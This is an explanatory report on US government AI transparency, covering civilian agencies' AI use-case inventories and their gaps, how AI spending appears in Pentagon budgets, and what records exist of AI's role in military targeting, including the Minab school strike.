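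Neither the executive order nor the CIO Council's guidance required agencies without AI to say so, so a missing list could mean either that the agency had no AI or that it had ignored the order. Lawrence and colleagues also saw only public documents. This matters less than it might, because the order required agencies to make the lists public, and the public would struggle to find a list that four kinds of search had missed.

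Compliance problems extended beyond inventories. Lawrence and colleagues could confirm the implementation of only about a quarter of the 45 requirements in one AI law and two executive orders. They blamed a shortage of staff and expertise, made worse by vague instructions, and recommended that future rules specify which agencies must report and what it means when an agency doesn't.

### What the auditors checked

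In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO assessed the quality of the fiscal 2022 AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Only about 200 of the uses were in operation.

Five of the 20 agencies gave complete information about every use they listed. The other 15 left gaps or made errors, such as omitting a use's stage of development or whether the agency could release the entry. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 correct their inventories. In March 2024 the Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its 2023 inventory to show that it had done so, but the auditors still found gaps. GAO's updates that year showed the recommendation still open at eight departments.

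This test was fairly lenient because the auditors checked only whether the entries for reported uses were complete. An agency could get full marks while leaving out half of its systems. Finding the omissions would have meant searching each agency for AI, which takes much longer than reading a spreadsheet.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the AI uses that 11 agencies reported in 2023 and 2024. The total rose from 571 to 1,110, and the number involving generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282. GAO chose agencies that had already reported using generative AI, so growth may well have been slower elsewhere. The auditors checked for duplicate and missing entries and considered the data reliable enough for "a general overview".

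Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because the CIO Council had clarified what counted as research and development.

### Why the totals disagree

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 3,611 uses in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Brookings and FedScoop both put the increase at about 70%. They agree on the 2025 total but use a higher one for 2024.

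The total of 1,757 matches the "more than 1,700" uses that the CIO Council announced in December 2024, when it counted 227 as rights- or safety-impacting. Brookings reports 351 such uses for that year and says they made up 16.5% of the inventory, which implies a total of about 2,130. So agencies appear to have added several hundred entries after the first publication, including over a hundred rights- or safety-impacting uses. The 70% figure is better because it includes the late entries.

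The number of agencies also differs by source. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted something, while Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. The other 15 may have reported that they had no AI, or sent only the form for common commercial software, but neither source explains the difference.

| Inventory year | Source | Agencies | AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | GAO | 20, of 23 examined | About 1,200 |
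| 2023 | Brookings | 21 | About 720 (implied) |
| 2024, first total | Government Executive | Not given | 1,757 |
| 2024, later total | Brookings | Not given | About 2,130 (implied) |
| 2025 | Government Executive | 56 | 3,611 |
| 2025 | Brookings | 41 | More than 3,600 |

The drop between 2022 and 2023 is odd, since agencies were very unlikely to be giving up AI in the first full year of ChatGPT. It may be partly because GAO examined agencies' full inventories, including entries they had not made public.

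NASA's example shows that an agency's total can rise or fall sharply without much change in the AI it uses. In fiscal 2022, NASA and the Commerce Department had the two longest lists in the government. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024, after the clarification about research, and 425 in 2025, after another change in the reporting requirements.

Without NASA, the government's total would have grown by about 50% in 2025 instead of 70%. The Energy Department, which also does a lot of research, more than quadrupled its list to 340. If that increase also came mainly from changes in reporting, the government's underlying growth would be closer to 40%, which is still fast.

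The total includes systems that are not yet in use or no longer in use. About 9% of the 2025 entries had been retired, according to FedScoop, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with a known stage were pilots or still in development. Perhaps a third were in full operation. But the inventory leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

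### High-impact uses

Agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in 2025, almost half of them (215) at VA. They ruled out another 110 that had been presumed high-impact.

DHS used the principal-basis test to rule out ELITE, a Palantir tool that immigration officers use to find leads. The department argued that the tool's outputs were "limited to normalized address data", FedScoop reported in January 2026. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the classification "jarring". An address can determine which house officers visit, which may significantly affect the person who lives there even if officers also consider other information.

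Brookings matched entries from 2024 and 2025 by agency and name to see whether agencies had relabelled their riskier systems when the category changed. It could follow 207 of the uses that agencies had marked as rights- or safety-impacting. Agencies relabelled 175 of these as high-impact and downgraded the other 32. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law-enforcement uses, and the downgraded systems included machine learning that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices by urgency. Eight other uses gained the high-impact label, including some in medical diagnosis and health care billing.

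It is somewhat reassuring that 85% of the matched uses kept their status, but 144 of the 351 such uses in the 2024 inventory, about two in five, have no match. Agencies may have retired them, renamed them or dropped them from the list. A permanent ID for each use would settle the question. OMB requires these IDs, but FedScoop found that some agencies do not maintain them.

Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing or appeals. A blank field does not prove that the safeguard is missing, because an agency may have tested a system and not filled in the form, but the public can't tell which is the case. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that VA's 2025 entries described its precautions in less detail than those from 2024, and that this gave her "a lot less confidence"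 in the care its staff were taking.

The 85% figure probably describes the inventory before agencies finished updating it. VA later filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its high-impact systems in operation. Those 90 are at least a fifth of all high-impact uses in operation, since there are 445 high-impact uses in total, so at most 80% could still be missing information.

### The April 2026 deadline

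OMB gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put its safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Some agencies had done all or most of the required work. VA completed its 90 entries and took four high-impact systems out of operation, retiring them or returning them to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. Its updated inventory lists a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

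Other answers did not quite match the inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring and had not finished the independent review. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, although it had retired a high-impact pilot since its previous inventory. Its inventory had no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

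Agencies could also meet the deadline by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with both of its deployed high-impact uses, two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system, and its one deployed high-impact use still fell short of the requirements. Energy's change may have been a sensible correction, since a general office assistant is an unlikely candidate for the high-impact label. Even so, a count of high-impact systems can fall either because an agency shut down a risky tool or because it changed a classification.

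The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. DHS had by then been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings rejected that excuse because the department had known the deadline for a year. One of DHS's high-impact systems was Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database.

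FedScoop found only one agency using a waiver, the official way to skip a safeguard. It covered a tool at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had waived the independent review, although it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected more waivers as agencies settle into the rules. Waivers may also be rare because an agency that decides a tool isn't high-impact avoids all of the safeguards without a waiver's yearly paperwork.

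### Later changes at Homeland Security

DHS posted its updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months late, FedScoop reported. The department had filled in most of the safeguard fields but moved some systems back to an earlier stage of deployment, according to FedScoop's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* news page. An outsider cannot tell from such a change whether officers stopped using the system or the earlier entry was wrong.

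In October the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans on particular uses. OMB's rules allow waivers only for the high-impact AI safeguards. Revising the directive presumably does not exempt the department from OMB's rules, but it removes a limit the department had set for itself.

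OMB first set a deadline of 2 December 2025 for the 2025 inventory, then moved it to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown. The next inventory may well be late too, as OMB has apparently not yet issued instructions for 2026.

### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms and helps them win federal contracts, published nothing for the first four years. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026) describes how that happened.

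In 2021 the Small Business Administration (SBA) adopted a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. It reported no AI use in 2021, 2022 or 2023 because officials, who had not asked anyone outside the office of the chief information officer, believed they had nothing to report. In 2024 the SBA introduced a form for staff across the agency to report their uses of AI, and compiled an internal list of 21 uses. It said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December 2024, but none appeared.

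When GAO asked why, officials could not say, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions. They also didn't know whether the agency had sent its list to OMB, as the rules required. In February 2026 they were still working out who should take over the job.

The SBA published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, six weeks after the deadline. It had paused all its AI a year earlier to review its policies, and the inventory contained seven uses. All seven had operational dates in 2025, yet officials told GAO that they were early-stage projects without users. The inventory therefore made the agency's AI look more advanced than it was. The SBA's *AI inventory* (2026) also lists common software separately, with estimated licence counts. These show roughly how many staff could use a tool, but not how often they used it or what for.

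In May, GAO recommended that the SBA write down its procedures and decide who is responsible for the inventory, and the SBA agreed. In September, the SBA's inspector general found that the agency also had no finished AI strategy and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and that its AI governance board had never met (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

The inspector general also found a pilot missing from the inventory. It looks for fraud in pandemic loans and appears to be part of the SBA's work with Palantir, which began with a $300,000 contract in January 2026. The SBA could fairly point out that the contract came after the year its inventory covered. Its managers instead told the inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector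 general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

Anyone could find the contract's price and title, "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", in federal contracting documents, but the inventory did not list the pilot. Even a complete inventory entry would not have shown how many borrowers the model flagged.

### Who can enforce the duty

OMB is the obvious enforcer, because it writes the rules and receives the lists. It also reviews agencies' budgets, which gives it leverage over departments that do not report, but it does not appear to have penalised any. OMB has also missed deadlines of its own. Congress told it to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI by October 2021, but Young's memo, which covered most of what the law required, did not arrive until March 2024.

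OMB's strongest sanction, set out in its 2025 memo, is that agencies must stop using any high-impact AI system whose risks they cannot adequately reduce. VA and Labor have withdrawn systems, which suggests that the rule has some effect. But the agency that wants to keep a tool also decides whether it is high-impact and whether its safeguards are good enough.

GAO and the inspectors general can investigate and publish their findings, but they can only recommend changes. GAO warned that the SBA's missing inventories weaken oversight by Congress and the public, but the SBA itself does not bear that loss.

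Congress can do more, and has started to with the SBA. In May 2026 the House Small Business Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the agency to report to Congress every year on its AI, including the benefits and risks, according to FedScoop. A second pending bill would give the agency 45 days to produce a plan for carrying out GAO's recommendation, though it would mostly order the SBA to do what the law already requires.

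Publicity may be the most effective pressure so far. Several agencies revised their inventories while reporters were asking about the April deadline, though the deadline may have been the cause. Publicity works best on departments that people already watch. Few reporters follow the SBA's software, and the agency missed four inventories before the omission became news.

According to GAO, the Advancing American AI Act requires inventories only through 2027. Unless Congress renews the requirement, the inventories will then depend on an executive order and OMB's guidance. The guidance has no end date, but a president can withdraw both.

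## What do US defence budgets show about AI?

The Defense Department submits nothing to OMB's AI inventory, so the main public record of military AI is the department's budget. The budget documents name some AI efforts and list the amount the Pentagon is requesting for each, sometimes with a schedule and the number of items it plans to buy. Nobody can add these lines up to a reliable total for AI, and they don't cover how commanders use the systems.

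### How defence money is organised

Congress normally passes two defence laws a year. The armed services committees write the authorization act, which sets policy and approves programmes. The appropriations committees write the appropriations act, which provides the money. The Pentagon sends these committees the same budget request, with justification books that explain it line by line.

The US defence budget has separate accounts for research, procurement (buying equipment), military pay, and operation and maintenance. The Pentagon sorts its research money into eight budget activities. The first seven run roughly from basic science to upgrades for equipment already in service, and the eighth is for software. Each activity is divided into program elements, each covering one effort. The R-1 document lists the program elements, and the P-1 lists the equipment to buy.

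For each program element, staff describe what they did with last year's money, what they plan to do next and when they expect to reach the main milestones. Procurement lines also include quantities. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $4.4 billion for the KC-46A tanker aircraft, including money for 15 new ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. A congressional committee can later check whether the 15 tankers arrived.

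Congress also uses these lines to control spending. The explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 act, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, defines the basic unit of control for research and procurement as the most specific item listed in the act, the committee reports, the R-1 or the P-1. For operation and maintenance, the unit is a whole account. The Pentagon sends Congress a finer breakdown of those accounts, but an AI subscription bought with a command's operating money is still a tiny part of a very large sum.

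Once the act passes, the Pentagon sends the committees a baseline, such as the Department of War's *FY 2026 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). (The department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The committees judge later moves of money between budget lines against this baseline, and must approve large ones.

These controls depend on the Pentagon's bookkeeping, which has never passed a full audit. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported that the department failed for the ninth time in November 2026. The Pentagon's comptroller is aiming for clean books in 2028. The budget therefore shows what Congress allowed more reliably than it shows how the money was spent.

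### Why the AI lines don't add up

Most military AI is a component of a larger system. A program element for an aircraft may pay for engines, a radar and software that sorts the radar's signals, with AI only in the software.

Each year the market-research firm Deltek searches the Pentagon's research and procurement requests for keywords. Its *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) puts programs related to AI and machine learning at $20.9 billion, of which $19.8 billion is research money. The total includes the full value of every program that uses any AI, because Deltek cannot separate the AI portion from the rest in the budget data.

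This makes the trend as hard to interpret as the total. The fiscal 2025 total was $2.4 billion lower than the fiscal 2023 total, although the number of AI-related programs had risen. Deltek traced the fall to one or two large programs in each part of the department, and many of the programs that shrank seemed from their titles to include a lot besides AI. The Pentagon could therefore have been spending more on AI while the total fell.

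Other figures are far lower. Deltek's separate count of contract awards implies a total of about $4 billion for defence AI over fiscal years 2022 to 2024. The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI development in fiscal 2022, a figure GAO said did not cover all of its AI investments. These sources measure different things in different years, but the gap between under $1 billion and over $20 billion is too wide for either to serve as an official total.

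The same difficulty arises outside AI. The Pentagon reported that it wanted $13.5 billion for defences against hypersonic missiles in fiscal 2027, but the Congressional Research Service could not find all the budget lines that make up that figure.

### The Pentagon's own inventory

The Pentagon has tried to list its AI at Congress's request. In April 2021 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's main AI office, sent Congress a first inventory of 685 projects and budget lines that included AI work. GAO examined the inventory in a March 2022 report.

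The inventory left out all classified work. It also left out activities funded with operation and maintenance money, because the office had not finished making those budget documents searchable by software. Officials could not estimate how many activities were missing. They also could not give a total for AI spending, since AI has no budget line of its own. Only 135 of the 685 activities in the inventory had appeared in the Pentagon's IT budget, whose reporting rules exempt AI embedded in most weapon systems.

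The office planned to fill these gaps in a second phase and to record spending on individual AI contracts by August 2022. But it had no full schedule for this work, and its roadmap ended in December 2021. GAO recommended a plan covering every requirement and milestone.

GAO has since closed that recommendation as implemented. After President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, OMB asked the Pentagon how it would capture its AI investments, and the answer included a roadmap with durations and completion dates. GAO decided this met the intent of its recommendation. The closure is therefore evidence that the Pentagon produced a plan, but not that it finished the inventory. GAO lists only one of the 2022 report's seven recommendations as open, on defining who is responsible for what when parts of the military work together on AI.

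The Pentagon's 2021 inventory listed projects and budget lines, and a single line can pay for a dozen uses of AI or for part of one. Even a finished version would differ from the civilian inventories, which list what AI is used for.

### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

Some AI efforts have their own budget line. The largest is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to test drones and the software that lets them operate and coordinate with little human control. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The $54.6 billion is nearly a sixth of all the research money in the Pentagon's request.

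The group absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era project that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023. The project aimed to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within 18 to 24 months, a target specific enough for outsiders to check.

The group's request is much harder to check. The Congressional Research Service gives quantities for many of the weapons in its tables, but none for the group. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said the group would develop capability in small steps, so "it's not that you're buying one set baseline". Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the military services would run many of the programmes. Officials have otherwise been "tight-lipped" about the group's work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

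The 242-fold increase also exaggerates how fast military spending on autonomy is growing. The Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across the department in fiscal 2026. Comparing the new money with that request suggests that the increase is roughly fourfold and that much of the rest comes from putting money under one heading. The categories don't match exactly, since Hurst described the new money as also covering "contested logistics", or moving supplies under attack.

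The same budget contains a second named line, the "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", at $29.5 billion.

### Speed against control

Only $1 billion of the group's request is in the ordinary defence budget. The Pentagon hoped to get the other $53.6 billion, and all the money for the AI Arsenal, through reconciliation, a procedure for passing certain spending and tax changes outside the yearly appropriations. According to the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026), the advantage is that a reconciliation bill needs only a majority vote, so Democrats could not demand more non-defence spending in return. Congress had never used the procedure for defence appropriations until 2025, according to Defense One (2026).

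Hurst's reasons had more to do with technology. He told reporters that reconciliation gives the Pentagon more time to commit the money, which suits one-time increases and fields that change quickly. Whitney said that drones and counter-drone weapons now evolve in weeks, while defence production usually takes years. The yearly budget is slow by comparison. The Pentagon published its line-by-line request in April 2026 for a fiscal year that began in October, and Congress had still not passed the appropriations act in early December. If the request had named a particular drone, the military might well have bought an obsolete one.

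This flexibility leaves Congress knowing less about where the money goes. In the 2025 reconciliation law, Congress provided about $152 billion for defence. It assigned the money to broad purposes and particular weapons, without the usual report linking each provision to budget lines, the Congressional Research Service notes. About $23 billion of it went to Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. Appropriators later complained that a lack of budget information had left them "unable to effectively assess resources available to specific program elements", Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

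The House's fiscal 2027 bill would cap the Pentagon's general authority to transfer money at $3 billion, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The reconciliation part of the group's request is nearly 18 times that cap.

The Senate Appropriations Committee also doubts that reconciliation money is faster. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* points out that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 money almost a year after the law passed, a slower pace than with ordinary appropriations. It adds that stopgap laws, which keep the government running when Congress misses its deadline, do not extend reconciliation programmes.

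The appropriators have an interest here, because under reconciliation the armed services committees write the defence provisions in their place. Slow spending is not necessarily a failure, since Hurst had presented the freedom to wait as an advantage. Still, speed is an awkward argument for a new fund when half of the previous one was uncommitted after nearly a year.

The officials' argument best supports letting the group switch between drones without asking Congress first. It gives no reason why Congress shouldn't learn afterwards what the group bought. Appropriators have already combined leeway with later reporting for munitions. In the fiscal 2026 act, they backed multiyear contracts and told the Pentagon to report on them twice a year until the manufacturers had delivered everything. A similar report on the group could list which drones it bought, how many, and which it abandoned.

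### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

As of 8 December 2026, Congress had enacted neither of the fiscal 2027 defence laws, and the group had received none of the $54.6 billion.

The two armed services committees and the House appropriators had each backed only the $1 billion in ordinary money. The Senate armed services bill would also limit the group's funds and the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required. In November the Senate appropriators offered $3 billion more for the group, spread across the military services, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, which calls the group the "Defense Autonomous Working Group". Even if that is added to the $1 billion, the group would get about 7% of the request.

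The rest looks unlikely. That same month House Armed Services chair Mike Rogers said the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen".

A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported on 7 December that Senate leaders were considering a package that combined another stopgap with the defence authorization act. A day later, House appropriators released their own stopgap, which contains full-year money for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the rest of defence (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). Stopgaps generally hold spending at existing levels, so the group is presumably still working with something close to its fiscal 2026 budget.

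The April budget request included $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, which readers could easily have mistaken for money the United States was about to spend. Budget requests are evidence of what the Pentagon wants. Journalists and analysts tend to quote them because they are detailed and come out months before any law.

### Maven becomes a program of record

The Pentagon plans to fund the Maven Smart System in a more conventional way. Maven is Palantir's AI-enabled software for running military operations, and US forces have used it widely against Iran. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make it a program of record by the end of September. This would give it a dedicated funding line and a place in the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's long-term spending plan, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

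Every regional command was already using Maven by then. Feinberg argued that the new status would provide "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). He put the Army in charge of all Maven contracts and moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Pentagon's chief AI office. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether it met the September deadline.

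Maven's cost is still unclear. isstracker.pl's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* describes a five-year request for $2.3 billion, which also covers a network that connects battlefield intelligence to weapons. PureSource News, an anonymous site, reports more than $1.5 billion for Maven within a larger fiscal 2027 program called Mission Command Applications. If both are right, the Pentagon would spend about two thirds of the five-year sum in the first year, so one of the reports probably mixes up one-year and five-year figures. Neither is a strong source, but the mistake is easy to make when the Pentagon budgets for Maven together with other software.

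Each way of organising the money gives Congress different information:

| Structure | Sums | Quantities | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement line, such as the KC-46A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research program element | Yes, but not the AI share | Seldom | Planned milestones |
| Program of record, such as Maven | Yes, for several years ahead | Depends on what it buys | Yes |
| Autonomous warfare group's request | One total, in two parts | None in the Congressional Research Service's tables | Loose by design |
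| Operation and maintenance account | Mostly for broad activities | No | No |

Congress can oversee AI software most closely when it is a program of record, because it then has a continuing budget line and a responsible manager. Congress can ask why the cost rose, or cut the funding. According to Bloomberg (2026), Feinberg also expected that making Maven a program of record would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for its performance. Test results would be useful to an overseer, but officers under pressure may rely on the software differently than they do in trials.

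None of these structures requires the Pentagon to report how many targets Maven suggested or how many of its suggestions officers rejected. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could have used the occasion to explain how it was "doing things the right way", but the official saw "a lack of transparency" instead.

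## What records exist of AI's part in military decisions?

The Pentagon has to tell Congress which autonomous weapons it has approved, but it does not appear to have to report how AI contributed to a particular attack or how often officers rejected the software's recommendations. After US missiles hit a school in Iran in February 2026, lawmakers asked whether AI had identified the target and whether a person had checked it. More than nine months later, they had no official answer.

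### How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets by themselves. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

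Senior officials review such a weapon twice. Before formal development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and the test plans. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman examine the test results, the training and the legal review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but lawyers must still review the weapon.

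Congress has added two reporting duties for the Pentagon. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 defence authorization act requires a yearly list of the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved, those that received a waiver and those still under review. Section 130g of title 10 of the US Code requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days.

Neither the Pentagon nor the committees appear to have announced that the first yearly list arrived. This is only weak evidence that the list is late, because committees often receive reports without publishing them. But it means the public can't tell how many autonomous weapons have been through the review, or whether any skipped it.

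Even a complete list would contain little information about use. An approved drone has one entry whether troops launch it three times or three thousand, and the entry doesn't show what the drone hit. The civilian AI inventory has the same limitation.

The review also leaves out a lot of military AI. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected. Palantir's Maven software also falls outside the review because it only makes recommendations.

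It makes sense to exempt software that only recommends targets, because an officer can still reject each one. Once a drone is choosing its own targets, people may have no further chance to step in, so officials need to settle their doubts beforehand. But an officer's power to reject targets is a safeguard only if the officer has enough time and information to judge them, and approving weapons in advance doesn't show whether officers do.

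### Maven in the Iran war

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to use against them. Staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

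Maven also works with Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Anthropic may know little about how the military used Claude. In an interview cited by Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran.

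The published figures do not show how often officers rejected the software's suggestions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) says that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It appeared in a partisan newsletter and relays Bloomberg's reporting under a headline that overstates it.

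Finding out how many of the software's suggestions the military struck would require matching the list of suggestions against the list of strikes, target by target. The two totals could be close even if officers rejected half of the suggestions and replaced them with targets from older lists.

In March, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, could not say whether a person approved every strike. He told NOTUS that he wasn't looking for such detail: "My plate is full already." Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said Congress needed "a lot more information" and promised to press for classified briefings.

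Rob Wittman, a Republican on the same committee, was confident that a person always decides whether to use a weapon. Wittman may be right, but Rogers's answer suggests that the committee had no records to confirm it.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 deaths, most of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths and said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are as high as 180.

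More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about civilian casualties and AI targeting. They asked whether Maven had identified the school in Minab as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. The military says people make the final decisions, but that doesn't fully answer the lawmakers, since an officer can approve a target without checking whether the intelligence behind it is still accurate.

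There is no official finding that AI chose the school. The most detailed account is a September Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, and Maven included it in that day's recommended targets. Some staff at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

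Semafor's sources blamed people and outdated information, not AI. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, but a reviewer who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that it was military. AI could still have contributed. If the record was wrong, Maven could have passed the error on to officers who took its recommendation as confirmation.

The military's computers already held the correct information. An analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, according to press reports summarised in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). But the tool that held the note was not connected to the main targeting database. Other staff looked at the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The letter also cites a report that the system had warned that its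 intelligence was old, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency".

Whether that last report is right matters to the question of AI's part, because software that raised no doubt about an outdated record failed differently from software whose warning somebody dismissed. But Erfan, also drawing on Bloomberg, says that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence and that it did not. Only a log of what appeared on the screen and who responded to it could settle which account is true.

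Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence for mistakes that people missed. This suggests that staff had been expecting a check that Palantir had not agreed to provide, though it does not prove that the old version was at fault.

There were also few people left to catch the error. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, Erfan reports, and no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike. On the first day, there was a strike every minute and a half on average, which would have made checks harder, though that average exaggerates the rush because planners had weeks to prepare before the war.

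### The unpublished investigation

By 5 March, the military had learned from an initial inquiry that US forces were probably responsible for the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A formal investigation followed, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that it would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike.

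Investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers that the inquiry was still "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). As of June the United States had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, Airwars notes.

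In July, more than 120 days after the strike on the school, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that an intelligence review tied to the strike had also been delayed. On 13 July, 25 Democratic senators gave the Pentagon a week to hand over the complete investigation, an unclassified version for the public and a plan to prevent another such strike. They also asked for a briefing.

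The report did not come out by the deadline. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to name a release date by 26 October. Bloomberg then reported that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by 8 December.

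In the meantime, the public has had to rely on leaks and the views of people outside the inquiry. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. His view fits what Bloomberg reported, but it doesn't establish what the person who made the decision knew.

Senior officials may have good reasons to spend time on a report like this, particularly if officers could face discipline. But those reasons would not explain timing its release for after an election, if Bloomberg's sources are right.

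Publishing the report would also cover only one of the thousand or so targets that US forces hit that day. Investigators examined this strike because missiles had killed children at a school that anyone could identify from satellite images. If an equally outdated record had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, there would probably have been no formal inquiry, and nobody would have counted the mistake.

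### Travel money as leverage

When lawmakers cannot get information about decisions, they can threaten to withhold funding, which they control. The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would limit the defence secretary's travel budget, as the fiscal 2026 defence act did. That act held back a quarter of the travel money for Hegseth's office until the committees received unedited video of US strikes on suspected drug-smuggling boats.

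Withholding the defence secretary's travel money can help Congress get documents that already exist, such as a video or a finished investigation. Travel is a small part of the defence budget, but losing the money is an immediate nuisance to the secretary, who can release the documents. The tactic is much less useful when Congress wants to know how many times officers rejected Maven's recommendations, because there may be no count to release.

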